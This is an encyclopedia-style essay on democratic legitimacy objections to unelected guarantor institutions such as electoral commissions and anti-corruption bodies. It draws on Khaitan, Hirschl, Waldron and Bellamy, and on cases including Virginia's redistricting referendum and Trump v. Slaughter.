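# Democratic legitimacy objections to unelected guarantor institutions

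## What guarantor institutions are and why their authority is disputed

Many modern constitutions set up public bodies outside the legislature, the executive and the ordinary courts, such as electoral commissions, anti-corruption agencies, auditors general and human rights commissions. Voters do not elect the people who run these bodies, yet part of their job is to tell elected politicians what they may not do. Constitutional scholars call many of them guarantor institutions because each is meant to guarantee a particular constitutional rule. Defenders believe fair democratic competition depends on them, while critics question whether an unelected body has the right to overrule elected politicians.

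### A commission in Virginia

A recent dispute in the US state of Virginia illustrates most of the problem. When a legislature draws electoral districts, the party in power can draw them to win more seats than its share of the vote would otherwise bring, a practice known as gerrymandering. In 2020, Virginia's voters amended the state constitution to move the job of drawing districts from the legislature to a commission of eight legislators and eight citizens. Under the ballot question, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Virginia Redistricting Commission Amendment (2020)*, the legislature could vote on the commission's maps but not change them, and the governor had no role. If the commission failed to produce a map, the Supreme Court of Virginia would draw one. Partisan disputes deadlocked the commission on its first attempt, in 2021, and the court took over.

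By late 2025 the Democrats, who controlled the legislature, wanted a new congressional map for the November 2026 elections, in response to other states that had started to redraw theirs between censuses. The plan would have turned a delegation split six to five between the parties into one expected to split ten to one, according to Justice D. Arthur Kelsey's (2026) opinion for the state's Supreme Court in *Scott v. McDougle*. The legislature could not enact such a map while the commission held its constitutional power, so it proposed an amendment to suspend the commission's role temporarily. Voters approved the amendment in April 2026 by 1,604,276 votes to 1,499,393, but on 8 May the court voided the result by four votes to three.

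The Virginia Supreme Court voided the redistricting referendum on procedural grounds. Virginia's legislature must pass a constitutional amendment twice, with an election to its lower house in between, before voters decide on it. Legislators first voted on 31 October 2025, four days before Election Day but six weeks after early voting opened, when more than 1.3 million people had already voted. The majority counted early voting as part of the election, so they held that the first vote came too late. The dissenters held that an election takes place on a single day, according to Ballotpedia's *Virginia Supreme Court voids election results for Virginia redistricting referendum* (2026). Three days after the ruling, the legislature's leaders asked the US Supreme Court to stay it, Virginia Business reported.

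### Khaitan's definition

In *Guarantor Institutions* (2021), the legal scholar Tarunabh Khaitan defines a guarantor institution as a "tailor-made" constitutional body that exists to give "a credible and enduring guarantee" to one particular "non-self-enforcing" constitutional rule. The body must have both "expressive" and "material" capacities.

A constitutional rule is non-self-enforcing when powerful actors have both the will and the capacity to frustrate it. One example is a rule that obliges a government to hold an election it may lose. In a parliamentary system, the governing party controls both the legislature that writes electoral law and the executive that would administer it if no independent body did. The American scholar Mark Tushnet calls this a conflict of interest. By contrast, governments can usually be relied on to keep public order, because they see unauthorised violence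 as a threat to themselves and have police and soldiers to suppress it. A legislative majority will likewise enforce the rule that its vote counts as the legislature's decision.

Khaitan uses "guarantee" roughly as people do when they say their savings guarantee them a comfortable retirement. A guarantee in this sense reduces a risk without eliminating it. The reduction must be large enough to be credible, and it must last, so a body can stop being a guarantor even if its legal powers stay the same. Khaitan thinks this has arguably happened to India's Central Information Commission.

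Expressive capacity is the ability to speak, whether by publishing a finding, criticising a minister or pronouncing a judgment. Material capacity is the ability to act on the world, for instance by counting ballots, gathering evidence or training officials. A court can annul an unfair electoral law, but it does not have the staff to run an election. Khaitan argues that courts would be the only guarantor institutions needed if expressive capacity were enough to secure every constitutional rule. Other guarantor institutions exist because some rules need executive capacity that the executive does not control.

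South Africa's Public Protector investigates improper conduct in government. In 2014 Thuli Madonsela, who then held the office, reported that the state had spent far more on President Jacob Zuma's private residence than his security could justify, and ordered him to repay the excess. He refused, and a parliamentary inquiry controlled by his own party exonerated him. The Constitutional Court then found that the president and the National Assembly had both failed in their constitutional duties, as Khaitan recounts in *A Fourth Branch of the State?* (2023). Madonsela could investigate and report, but she needed the court's backing to enforce her order.

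"Tailor-made" means each body is a specialist. An electoral commission deals only with elections, whereas parliaments, cabinets and constitutional courts deal with everything within their function. Khaitan expects specialists to give the rule they protect enormous weight whenever it conflicts with another public interest, and to compromise mostly for tactical reasons, such as fear of a backlash. Tushnet criticises this habit as "mission commitment". Khaitan declines to judge it and says only that it has consequences "both good and bad".

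Whether a guarantee is credible depends a good deal on a country's political culture, which no drafter can write into a constitution. Khaitan names three ingredients that a drafter can supply:

- expertise, which includes political judgement as well as technical knowledge;
- independence from whoever is able and willing to frustrate the rule, usually the governing party but sometimes, depending on the rule, large companies;
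- accountability to those who are able and willing to secure the rule, such as the opposition, civil society organisations and independent media.

Accountability here means a duty to inform and answer to a forum that can pass judgment and impose consequences, a definition close to the political scientist Mark Bovens's. Khaitan adds that the choice of forum matters. For example, an electoral commission that answers only to the prime minister is accountable to the wrong person.

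Virginia's commission only partly meets these tests. It has a single task and constitutional protection, but half its members are legislators, who have a stake in where district lines are drawn.

### Regulators, courts and the "fourth branch"

Most states also have expert agencies that regulate energy, banking or medicine with some independence from ministers. Like guarantor institutions, they may make rules, investigate breaches and decide cases, but their legal standing is different. Khaitan describes guarantor institutions as doubly constitutional because both the body and the rule it secures are constitutional. A regulator of professional standards often has no constitutional protection for itself or its rules. A welfare regulator may enforce a constitutional right to housing or health care while remaining an agency that the government can abolish. More rarely, a constitution protects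 a body but not its rules, as with a public service commission that must apply whatever hiring criteria the current government sets.

"Constitutional" here means entrenched, or protected from change by an ordinary majority. Either a written text or settled political practice can provide this protection, and Khaitan's working test is whether a change would need some support from the opposition. He insists on entrenching the body that enforces a rule as well as the rule itself, because a government that cannot repeal the rule may still be able to abolish that body or deprive it of resources. He points out that in Britain the Elections Act 2022 eroded the Electoral Commission's independence. He calls the British bodies only "putative" guarantors, and compares a governing party that can reshape them to a player who also referees the match and rewrites its rules.

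The Canadian province of Alberta shows what can happen to a body without this protection. Its electoral boundaries commission can only recommend maps, which the legislature may amend and must pass into law before they take effect, according to Rural Municipalities of Alberta's *Alberta Electoral Boundaries Commission Submits Final Report to Cabinet* (2026). Commissioners appointed by the governing United Conservative Party dissented from the March 2026 report and offered alternative maps, which critics called an attempt at rigging. The government then moved to start again with a new advisory panel. The premier, Danielle Smith, said this followed a suggestion from the commission's chair, who had proposed extra seats to save two rural districts, according to Calgary Journal's *Government motion passes to take second run at redrawing Alberta's electoral ridings* (2026). New maps passed in November,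 and Global News' *New Alberta riding maps pass in legislature* reported that the opposition called them cheating. The government needed neither a referendum nor a constitutional amendment to set the commission's work aside.

Courts also differ from guarantor institutions in that even a specialised constitutional court defends the constitution as a whole, acts mainly after someone complains of a breach, and relies on others to carry out its orders. Khaitan's definition therefore excludes most constitutional courts. He suggests that Bangladesh pushed a judge too far into executive work when, for a time, it had its chief justice form an interim government to oversee elections. Critics of guarantor institutions have nevertheless borrowed much of the older democratic objection to constitutional courts.

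Scholars often group all these newer bodies as a "fourth branch" of the state, a loose label that can cover central banks, statistics offices and broadcasting authorities. Khaitan leaves open whether guarantor institutions form a branch. In the United States, the label has long referred instead to regulatory agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission, which polices business competition. Those agencies rest on ordinary statutes, so they are regulators under Khaitan's definition.

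The term "guarantor institution" does not imply approval. Iran's Council of Guardians qualifies, because it guarantees the constitution's commitment to an Islamic state. Khaitan says that whether a given body is desirable is a separate question. The answer depends on whether the body reduces risk on balance, whether it is good overall, and whether something else would do the job better.

### The counter-majoritarian difficulty

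The American law professor Alexander Bickel coined the phrase "counter-majoritarian difficulty" in *The Least Dangerous Branch* (1962) to describe a problem with the US Supreme Court's power to strike down statutes. When judges use this power, they act against the representatives of the current majority, and voters cannot remove those judges at the next election. Bickel wanted the court to keep this power, but he thought it needed a justification that elections could not provide.

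Guarantor institutions face the same demand to justify their authority as courts do, and in one respect a stricter one. Judges mostly wait for a case and then decide it by legal argument, while an electoral commission may write rules, run the vote and decide the disputes that follow.

The Virginia case shows that it can be hard to identify which majority should count. Jay Jones, the state's Democratic attorney general, said that the ruling followed "a dangerous trend of tilting power away from the people". But the people had also created the commission, in 2020, by a much wider margin than they voted to suspend it. Kelsey gave no weight to the size of any majority. He wrote that the state's lawyers had insisted that the court could not review the amendment before the referendum, and that if the popular vote ruled out review afterwards, no court could ever enforce the amendment procedure.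 This is a good answer to the claim that a referendum cures every earlier procedural defect, but it does less to explain why four judges' reading of the word "election" should outweigh a majority of more than 100,000.

Such a voter might be making either of two claims, because "legitimacy" has two meanings. A body has normative legitimacy if it has the right to exercise power, and perceived legitimacy if the public accepts that it has that right. It can have one without the other. An honest electoral commission may be widely hated after a close result, and a captured one may be popular. Surveys can measure perceived legitimacy, but not whether a body deserves it.

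Khaitan makes the normative claim that a guarantor institution is legitimate if the rule it protects is legitimate and its design makes it effective enough at protecting that rule. He also predicts that people will regard it as legitimate only if the party that won the last election and some of the parties that lost have confidence in it. The prediction is testable, and the politicians' reactions in Virginia suggest how hard its condition is to meet. President Trump called the ruling a "huge win for the Republican Party", while the Democrats' campaign called it a troubling moment for democracy. The normative test is more open to dispute. It considers a body's purpose and performance but leaves out how its members came by their power, which is where most democratic critics begin.

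### Four complaints

Those critics often treat four separate complaints as one: who sits on the body, who can remove its members, what it may decide, and how far anyone can reverse its decisions. Each complaint calls for a different remedy, and a body may be open to one complaint but not the others.

Complaints about membership concern how members are chosen. Countries that appoint their guarantors often give opposition parties a say in the choice, sometimes along with judges and civil society groups. In Khaitan's account, the aim is to keep the work from favouring any party without pretending that it is unpolitical. This may satisfy the parties that have a say, but it does little for those that don't, and Khaitan himself warns that joint control of elections by government and opposition can shut out everyone else.

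A government may be able to dismiss an official it had no say in choosing. The first draft of South Africa's 1996 constitution let a simple majority of the National Assembly remove the Public Protector. The Constitutional Court refused to certify that provision, and removal now requires both a finding of misconduct, incapacity or incompetence and a two-thirds vote. In the United States, by contrast, the Supreme Court held on 29 June 2026, by six votes to three, that Congress may not restrict the president's power to dismiss members of independent executive agencies, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026). Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Federal Trade Commission exercises executive power, so the president must control it. The decision overturned a 1935 precedent, but in another case decided the same day the court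 did not let the president fire an official of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*.

Even a well-chosen and secure official may claim too much power. Constitutions tend to state a guarantor's task in broad terms, such as the conduct of free and fair elections, and leave the body to fill in the details. India's Election Commission enforces a Model Code of Conduct against political parties, although the code lacks the force of law. A statute gave Madonsela 30 days to investigate a member of the executive, but she read the limit as a guideline, reasoning that a minister's accountability could not simply lapse after a month. Khaitan considers this flexibility useful in a document meant to last, but to a critic it can look like officials deciding the extent of their own powers.

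Who made a decision, and on what authority, matters more when the decision is hard to undo, and some guarantor institutions' decisions are much harder to undo than others. Alberta's legislature could discard a map by passing a law. In Virginia the legislature can reject the commission's map but cannot amend it, and taking the power back requires two legislative votes, an election between them and a referendum. That is a high barrier, but voters can overcome it. Ballotpedia's *Signatures submitted in Colorado for initiative* (2026) notes that Californians did much the same in 2025, when they approved a map that their legislature had drawn. According to the California Secretary of State's official analysis, the state's commission will draw districts again after the 2030 census.

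Proponents of an AI oversight branch envision a constitutionally independent body that checks how governments, and possibly companies, build and use advanced AI. If it could block an elected government's decisions, all four complaints would apply to it.

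## The populist objection: independent bodies serve an elite

Of those four complaints, the one about who sits on independent bodies has the most force in electoral politics. Populism is politics that sets a single "people" against a corrupt elite and claims to speak for that people. Populists see independent bodies as places where an elite can hold on to power after it has lost an election. Their argument has four steps:

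1. The people are sovereign, so public power is rightful only when the people control those who use it.
2. The officials who run independent bodies come from one social and professional class and share its interests.
3. These bodies block policies that the people voted for.
4. The people's elected leaders should therefore bring the bodies under their control or abolish them.

Leaders on both the left and the right have argued this way. In February 2024, Mexico's left-wing president, Andrés Manuel López Obrador, proposed scrapping autonomous agencies he called "costly and elitist", and Congress abolished seven of them later that year. On the right, Donald Trump said in his 2017 inaugural address that he was taking power from Washington and "giving it back to you". When the US Supreme Court widened his power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies in June 2026, he praised the decision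 for "greatly increasing Presidential Power", according to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*. Lucas and O'Neil (2026) celebrated the ruling in the conservative Daily Signal article *Supreme Court Deals Massive Blow to the Deep State* as a defeat for the "deep state", a name for permanent officials who supposedly work against elected leaders.

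Trump described the power as going to the people in 2017 and to the president in 2026. To connect the two statements, the argument needs the premise that whoever wins an election speaks for the people as a whole. Critics of populism concentrate on that premise, while scholars who take the populist complaint seriously have written more about elites and the institutions that elites design.

### Elites who expect to lose

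The political scientist Ran Hirschl (2004) argues in *The Political Origins of the New Constitutionalism* that the Second World War cannot explain why so many countries gave judges the power to strike down laws in the late twentieth century. He is responding to the common view that the war taught democracies how badly majorities can treat minorities, so they limited their own power. He argues that the timing does not fit, because Canada adopted its charter of rights in 1982, New Zealand its bill of rights in 1990 and Britain its Human Rights Act in 1998, and none of them had just changed its political system. The Netherlands long refused to let judges review statutes, yet in his view individual freedom was no worse off there than in the United States.

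Hirschl's "hegemonic preservation" thesis describes a bargain among three groups. Politicians who are losing control of elected institutions want to protect their policies from the next majority. Business leaders want property rights and open markets shielded from legislatures, and senior judges want influence and prestige. Judges and business leaders would welcome stronger courts at almost any time, so Hirschl attributes the timing of reform to the politicians. They give up some of their own power because they expect the new limits to constrain their rivals more.

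He expects the bargain only when the courts have a reputation for impartiality, the threatened elite largely controls judicial appointments, and the judges' past decisions match that elite's preferences. He sees a similar logic behind other independent bodies. Established companies, for instance, may support strict environmental regulation because it often costs new competitors more.

A simpler theory treats independent courts as a form of insurance. A party has reason to strengthen judges only if it may soon lose. Hirschl cites the legal scholar Tom Ginsburg's comparison of South Korea, where three parties of about equal strength created a fairly strong constitutional court in 1988, with Taiwan, where a single dominant party left the court weak. The difference between the theories matters to the populist case because insurance protects whichever party loses, giving every party some reason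 to want it, while hegemonic preservation protects one social group for as long as the arrangement lasts.

Hirschl thinks the insurance theory is too narrow, partly because of Israel, one of the four countries in his *The Political Origins of Judicial Empowerment through Constitutionalization* (2000). Leading members of both the main governing party and the main opposition party backed Israel's 1992 constitutional reform, and they could hardly all have expected to lose the next election. He argues that these politicians shared the outlook of a secular middle class whose influence was under threat. A later government's plan to curb the judiciary set off what the Israeli law professor Yoav Dotan (2023) calls a "huge wave of public protest". This suggests that more than a handful of insiders value a strong court, but it still fits Hirschl's account if the protesters came mainly from the middle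 class he describes.

His most detailed example in the 2004 article is South Africa. The Boer president Paul Kruger had called judicial review "a principle invented by the Devil", and white governments rejected it for most of the twentieth century. In the mid-1980s the justice minister, H.J. Coetsee, was still saying that a bill of rights would go against Afrikaner tradition. About two years later, in April 1986, he asked the country's Law Commission to study the subject. The commission, which had no black members, recommended an entrenched bill of rights in 1989 and warned against "the dictatorship of a democratic majority". By 1993 the governing National Party, which was about to lose its parliamentary majority, had published its own draft. The draft protected citizens against the state but would not have let employees sue employers for violating their rights. The party also pressed for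 strong property rights and narrow rights to strike and bargain collectively. Its chief negotiator, Roelf Meyer, later said of the first stage of the talks that "we got what we wanted".

This is strong evidence about motive, because the same party reversed its position just as it realized it would lose power. It is weaker evidence about whom the constitution has served since. The African National Congress, the liberation movement that was about to take power, had proposed its own bill of rights in 1988. The final text protects property but also allows land reform, and it includes rights to housing and health care. The new Constitutional Court abolished the death penalty in its first landmark rights decision. It later backed the Public Protector against President Zuma, which does not seem to have preserved any white privilege.

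Hirschl's thesis also fits some independent bodies better than others. An elite that fears the majority has an obvious reason to take interest rates or property law out of politics. But an honest vote count does not protect such an elite, because it expects to lose a fair election. The insurance theory better explains electoral commissions, which protect a losing party's chance to compete again.

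### Populism within a constitution

Bojan Bugarič, a law professor at the University of Sheffield, argues in *The Constitution Against the People* (2025) that since the 1990s many countries have lived under "neoliberal constitutionalism", in which independent central banks, constitutional courts, regulatory agencies and international agreements keep economic decisions away from elected majorities. Voters could still change their government, but they had much less say over trade, budgets or the movement of capital. When factories closed and secure jobs disappeared, many voters turned to populists. Bugarič treats populism mainly as a symptom of this system's failure, but he accepts that authoritarian forms of populism threaten courts, the media and minorities.

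He has developed the argument with Mark Tushnet, the American scholar who described a governing party's control of elections as a conflict of interest. Their earlier book, *Power to the People*, argues that populism often expresses democratic aspirations and need not be hostile to democracy. Britton-Purdy's *The (not so) Secret Life of Constitutionalism and Its Discontents* draws out a further claim from that book, that limits on majority rule can provoke the insurgent movements they are expected to restrain.

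Tushnet and Bugarič (2026), in *Constitutionalism and Its Discontents*, propose a "thin" constitutionalism in which constitutions do less. They object to constitutions that commit a country to detailed economic and social policies, such as the balanced budgets favoured by the right or the welfare and environmental rights favoured by the left. They also doubt that better institutional design will save democracy, because every remedy may worsen the problem it was meant to solve, and they put more trust in political mobilisation. Their argument is compatible with keeping an electoral commission, which protects the voting that a thin constitution relies on.

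Bugarič's main example of constitutional populism is the New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's programme of regulation, public works and social insurance in the 1930s. It greatly expanded the American state and, in Bugarič's judgement, stayed broadly faithful to the constitution. But in 1937 Roosevelt tried to overpower the Supreme Court, which had struck down some of his laws, by asking Congress for up to six additional justices. He told radio listeners that the country had to "save the Constitution from the Court and the Court from itself". The Senate, where his party held a large majority, rejected the plan. The example supports the claim that a populist programme can succeed within a constitution, although in this case that depended on other elected politicians refusing their leader.

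Thin constitutionalism is risky because a country cannot count on that refusal. Gamboa, in *Constitutionalism in Times of Democratic Backsliding*, notes research showing that firmly entrenched institutions that keep a minority in power help would-be autocrats to rise, but also that weakly entrenched institutions are easier for them to dismantle.

### The unitary executive theory and *Trump v. Slaughter*

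In the United States, the demand for elected control also has a legal version, the unitary executive theory. Under this theory, the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss any official who exercises it.

The idea has appealed to presidents of both parties. In 1933 Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey, a Republican member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The law allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and Roosevelt cited none of these. The Supreme Court ruled against him in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. Two years later a committee that Roosevelt had appointed complained that Congress was creating a "headless 'fourth branch'" of government.

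*Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court ruling that pleased Trump, overturned that precedent. In March 2025 he had dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, including Rebecca Slaughter, whom he had nominated in 2018. He alleged no misconduct and told them only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

Chief Justice Roberts's majority opinion began with Article II, which vests "the executive Power" in a single president. He reasoned that the president needs officers to help carry out the laws, but the power they use remains the president's. If they could use it against the president's wishes, voters would not know whom to hold responsible. Alexander Hamilton had likewise written in 1788 that dividing executive power "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". Roberts also relied on the First Congress, which he read as recognising the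 president's removal power in 1789. In the debate there, James Madison described a "chain of dependence" running from the lowest officer through the president to the community. The majority held that the FTC's members belong in that chain because the agency makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues in court under some 80 statutes. Roberts added that an agency insulated from the president is still subject to politics, because Congress tends to gain the influence the president loses.

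Roberts agrees with populists that voters must be able to control public power through the people they elect, but his argument applies to commissioners of any social class. It depends on voters being able to punish poor use of power at elections. When power is exercised poorly, he wrote, the people know whom to blame "and whom to fire". They cannot fire a second-term president, who is barred from standing again, but they can punish the president's party.

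Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with two colleagues, replied that the Constitution values stability and impartial administration as well as accountability to the president. Presidents already had considerable influence over the FTC. They chose its chair, could shape its policy through the budget process and could dismiss a member for neglect or misconduct, and its priorities shifted from one administration to the next. The law allows no more than three of its five members to belong to one party, but she pointed out that a president who can dismiss members at will can get around this rule by removing the opposition's appointees. By the time of the ruling, the commission had only two members.

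Sotomayor also used the democratic argument against the majority. Elected Congresses had created agencies of this kind for well over a century, and more than a dozen presidents had gone along with it, but six unelected judges then ruled that the arrangement had been unconstitutional all along. Roberts answered that elected politicians cannot amend the Constitution by habit, however many of them agree. This is a reasonable legal answer, but it means that judges are enforcing a higher law against the choices of elected majorities, and populists object when independent bodies do the same.

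Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority but was uneasy about the result. He argued that Congress might never have let independent agencies write rules and judge cases if it had known that presidents would control them. Now, he wrote, the fourth branch's powers "have just been reassigned to the President". A simple majority in Congress could grant these powers, but taking them back may require a majority large enough to override a presidential veto. As one example of the reach of regulators' power, he cited the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses broadcasters. In 2025 the chairman hinted at further action if broadcasters did nothing about a late-night host's remarks.

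The ruling decided only the FTC's case, although dozens of agencies have similar protections, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Congress can still require a quorum or a supermajority vote before a commission acts. The majority also accepted that Congress may set up independent bodies to help with its own work, such as gathering information. In a separate case, the court split five to four in protecting the Federal Reserve's governors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). That majority reasoned that central banking has a separate history dating to the country's first national banks. Justice Clarence Thomas called the decision "an unprecedented incursion on the Executive Branch", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)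 reported.

*Slaughter* doesn't cover bodies created by a constitution. Roberts objected that Congress had used a statute to take away power that the Constitution gives to the president. South Africa's constitution gives the Public Protector a task directly, so the officeholder isn't using the president's power. The ruling doesn't apply to Virginia's redistricting commission either, because a state constitution established it. It would apply to an American AI oversight body that Congress created by statute and allowed to make binding rules or sue companies, but a constitutional amendment could exempt that body. Hamilton's worry that dividing power obscures who is to blame does apply in other countries, where constitution-makers have to weigh it against the danger of letting a government judge its own conduct.

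### Who speaks for the people

The political theorist Jan-Werner Müller attacks the premise that an election winner speaks for the whole people. In *What Is Populism?* (2016) he observes that every opposition party criticises elites, so doing so is not enough to make someone a populist. Populists also claim that they alone represent the people. If that were true, rival parties would be illegitimate and their voters would not really belong to the people. Müller's examples include Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who replied to his critics, "We are the people. Who are you?"

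Voters disagree with one another. Virginians split almost evenly over suspending their redistricting commission, and both sides are part of the people of Virginia. Müller can accept that the people are sovereign and still deny that a leader with 52 per cent of the vote may change the rules for the next election however he likes. On his view, a body that protects the losing side's chance to win next time protects part of the people.

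Tushnet and Bugarič would not call every populist an enemy of pluralism, and some of their disagreement with Müller is about how to define populism. Müller defines populists partly by their claim to be the only representatives of the people, which excludes Roosevelt. Bugarič counts the New Deal as populist because it was a mass response to an economic crisis. Both sides could agree to judge leaders by whether they accept that opponents may legitimately win and govern.

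Populists' conduct in office also counts against their argument. Müller notes that they denounce institutions while in opposition but are content with institutions they control. In 2004 Hugo Chávez's supporters in Venezuela's legislature enlarged the Supreme Tribunal from 20 judges to 32 and filled the new seats with allies, and governing parties in Hungary and Poland later packed courts and media regulators with loyalists. In the United States, Trump kept the FTC and its powers but removed its Democratic commissioners. If these leaders objected to how much power unelected officials have, one would expect them to reduce it. They kept it and changed the officials instead, which suggests that they objected to the people who held it.

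A populist can answer that every government appoints its friends and that the old elite did so for decades. This answer has some merit, but a populist who gives it can no longer claim that the change returns power to the people.

### Who gets appointed

Evidence about the social background of these officials is patchy, but some of the clearest figures concern judges. The Sutton Trust, a British education charity, and the government's Social Mobility Commission found in *Elitist Britain* (2019) that 65 per cent of senior judges had attended private schools, compared with 29 per cent of members of parliament and about 7 per cent of the population.

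Other appointees fit the populist description less well. Gorsuch recounts that Humphrey joined the FTC after losing a race for the Senate, and that party loyalty seems to have counted for more than expertise. Humphrey also had close ties to timber interests that the commission had investigated. Populists could fairly call him a member of an elite, but elected politicians had put him on the commission.

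It is therefore plausible that one class staffs courts and other bodies that require legal or financial training, but critics need to show this case by case. Where it is true, the direct remedy is to change how members are chosen, for example by reserving seats for ordinary citizens, as Virginia's commission does. Giving a president control over appointments does not widen the pool of candidates.

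Populists are sometimes right that these bodies block what voters chose. Romania's Constitutional Court, for instance, annulled the 2024 presidential election after the first round. But guarantors also act against conduct that voters never chose, such as the spending of public money on improvements to Jacob Zuma's house in South Africa.

The objection is therefore strongest against bodies that settle questions on which voters reasonably disagree, such as how much unemployment to risk in order to reduce inflation, and weakest against bodies that keep elections fair, since populists rely on elections to show what the people want. The US Supreme Court came close to reversing that order in its June 2026 decisions. The Federal Reserve kept its protection, but Gorsuch listed the Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, among the agencies that had been independent in practice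 "until today".

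## The political constitutionalist objection: citizens should settle disputes as equals

Populists have little reason to oppose an electoral commission that only counts votes. But some commissions also decide who may stand for office, and one that keeps a popular candidate off the ballot takes a choice away from voters. Political constitutionalists can object to this without claiming that the commissioners belong to an elite or that the candidate speaks for the people. They believe that elections, parties and parliaments limit power better than unelected bodies that enforce a higher law. They argue that citizens disagree in good faith about what justice requires, so the fair way to settle a dispute is to give each citizen an equal say.

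Most of this literature is about judges, and the argument needs some adjustment before it fits an election commission or an anti-corruption agency.

### Waldron's case against judicial review

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron set out the best-known version of this objection in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006). He objects to "strong" judicial review, which lets judges strike down a law, or refuse to apply it, because they think it violates rights. He does not attack weaker kinds, such as Britain's, where judges can declare a statute incompatible with human rights but it stays in force unless elected politicians change it.

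Waldron's argument is conditional. It applies to a society with four features:

1. Its democratic institutions are in reasonably good order. All adults can vote, elections are fair and regular, and the legislature can reform the electoral system if representation becomes unequal.
2. Its courts are also in reasonably good order. Judges are independent and mostly unelected, and they decide cases that litigants bring to them.
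3. Most citizens and officials take individual and minority rights seriously.
4. They nevertheless disagree, substantially and in good faith, about what those rights are.

Waldron was tired of hearing that critics of judicial review do not believe in rights, so he assumed a society that is committed to rights and even has a written bill of rights. His argument depends mostly on the fourth assumption, that people who share this commitment still disagree about what rights require. Two people who both value free speech may disagree about whether the law should ban racist hate speech, and a clause that protects free speech will bear on their dispute without settling it. Waldron thinks the same is true of abortion, affirmative action and limits on campaign spending. He concludes that reasonable people will go on disagreeing about these questions, even if they have right answers, while their society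 needs a single law on each.

Somebody therefore has to decide, and Waldron finds no general reason to expect better decisions from courts. A good judge attends to precedent, legal texts and doctrine, so a dispute about abortion can turn into one about the meaning of a few words. Waldron admires the British Parliament's debates on abortion, homosexuality and the death penalty in the 1960s, in which members could argue about the issues themselves. He concedes that legislatures sometimes act in panic or repeat slogans, but he regards this as a malfunction, whereas he thinks courts are legalistic even when they work well. That comparison is generous to legislatures and supports, at most, his more modest conclusion that neither institution is clearly better at identifying people's rights.

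Waldron then considers fairness to a citizen who has lost an argument about rights. She may ask why those particular people were entitled to decide it, and why they did not give more weight to the members who agreed with her. A legislature can answer both questions fairly well. She had the same vote as everyone else in choosing its members, and they decided by majority vote, which gives each opinion as much weight as it can have without counting for more than the others. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for a choice between two options, majority rule is the only procedure that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and always lets one extra vote break a tie. Waldron argues that majority voting at both stages comes reasonably close to a vote among all citizens.

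A court has a weaker answer. US Supreme Court justices can say that an elected president nominated them and an elected Senate confirmed them, but Waldron calls this "staggeringly inadequate" beside the credentials of legislators who regularly face the voters. The justices also settle disagreements by majority vote, but fairness cannot justify letting five outvote four, because they represent nobody and have no personal claim to an equal say.

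A defender of courts could try to justify voting among judges on the ground that it tends to produce the right answer. Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, shows that if each member of a group is more likely to be right than wrong, and members judge independently, a majority of the group is more likely to be right than a typical member. Waldron points out that the theorem favours larger groups. If each member has a 60 per cent chance of being right, a majority of nine judges will be right about 73 per cent of the time, and a majority of 500 legislators almost always. In practice the gap is much smaller, because legislators who follow a party whip do not judge independently.

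Waldron concludes that in such a society the legislature should have the last word on rights, because giving it to a court disenfranchises citizens and brings no reliable gain.

*In Defense of Judicial Review* points out that an opponent of judicial review must show more than a loss of procedural fairness, since better decisions might be worth that loss. Richard Fallon (2008) argues in *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review* that outcomes can justify review. One argument for this is that if it is worse for a state to violate a right than to protect one too generously, a law should have to get past both a legislature and a court, even if judges are no wiser than legislators. This argument is weaker when there are rights on both sides. By Waldron's count, American courts struck down about 170 labour laws between 1880 and 1935, and a worker could reasonably have thought that the courts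 were the ones violating rights.

Allan Hutchinson (2009), a Canadian legal scholar, doubts that anyone has reliable grounds for calling a decision about rights correct. If he is right, arguments about which institution decides better rest on prior views about who should decide. This would support Waldron's conclusion, but it relies on a scepticism that Waldron avoids.

### Party competition and insulated elites

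Waldron explains why equal votes are fair, and the political theorist Richard Bellamy explains how they protect people. Bellamy writes in the republican tradition, which holds that people are dominated when someone else can interfere in their lives arbitrarily. Theopolis Institute's *Political Constitutionalism* (2017), an essay on Bellamy's book of the same name, quotes his claim that the tyranny of the majority is "largely mythical". A party that wants to govern has to win over many different minorities and keep listening to them, because a rival will court any it neglects. Bellamy argues that judicial review weakens this pressure and lets privileged minorities protect their position against everyone else.

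Bellamy's mechanism protects only groups that a party might need. Waldron accepts that some minorities are so isolated and face so much hostility that nobody has reason to form a coalition with them, and he says his own argument fails in such cases. The mechanism also works only if parties can compete. A governing party has much less reason to listen to anyone if it can bar its rivals from the ballot, or if it has allies on an election commission who will do so.

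Martin Loughlin, a professor of public law at the London School of Economics, is more hostile to constitutional limits. According to LSE's *Against Constitutionalism* (2022), his book describes how constitutionalism grew from a fading theory of limited government into the world's most influential philosophy of governing. Loughlin supports constitutional democracy but calls constitutionalism an ideology. Its followers treat the constitution as a permanent and comprehensive scheme of fundamental law that expresses the nation's identity, and they trust judges to work out what it requires. In the summary given by Tushnet's *For Constitutionalism* (2023), Loughlin charges that this ideology keeps public power in the service of "narrow, wealthy elites". Hirschl's account of elites who expect to lose power explained why politicians might create strong courts, and Loughlin's account adds a reason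 why the public might go on deferring to them.

Loughlin is less radical about institutions than this suggests. Replying to his critics in *Constitutionalism*, he agrees that a constitution should list basic rights and that courts should keep public bodies within their lawful authority (Loughlin, 2023). He objects when judges decide contested political questions and present the result as interpretation. He warns that a court loses its own authority and undermines that of the whole regime when the public comes to see it as political.

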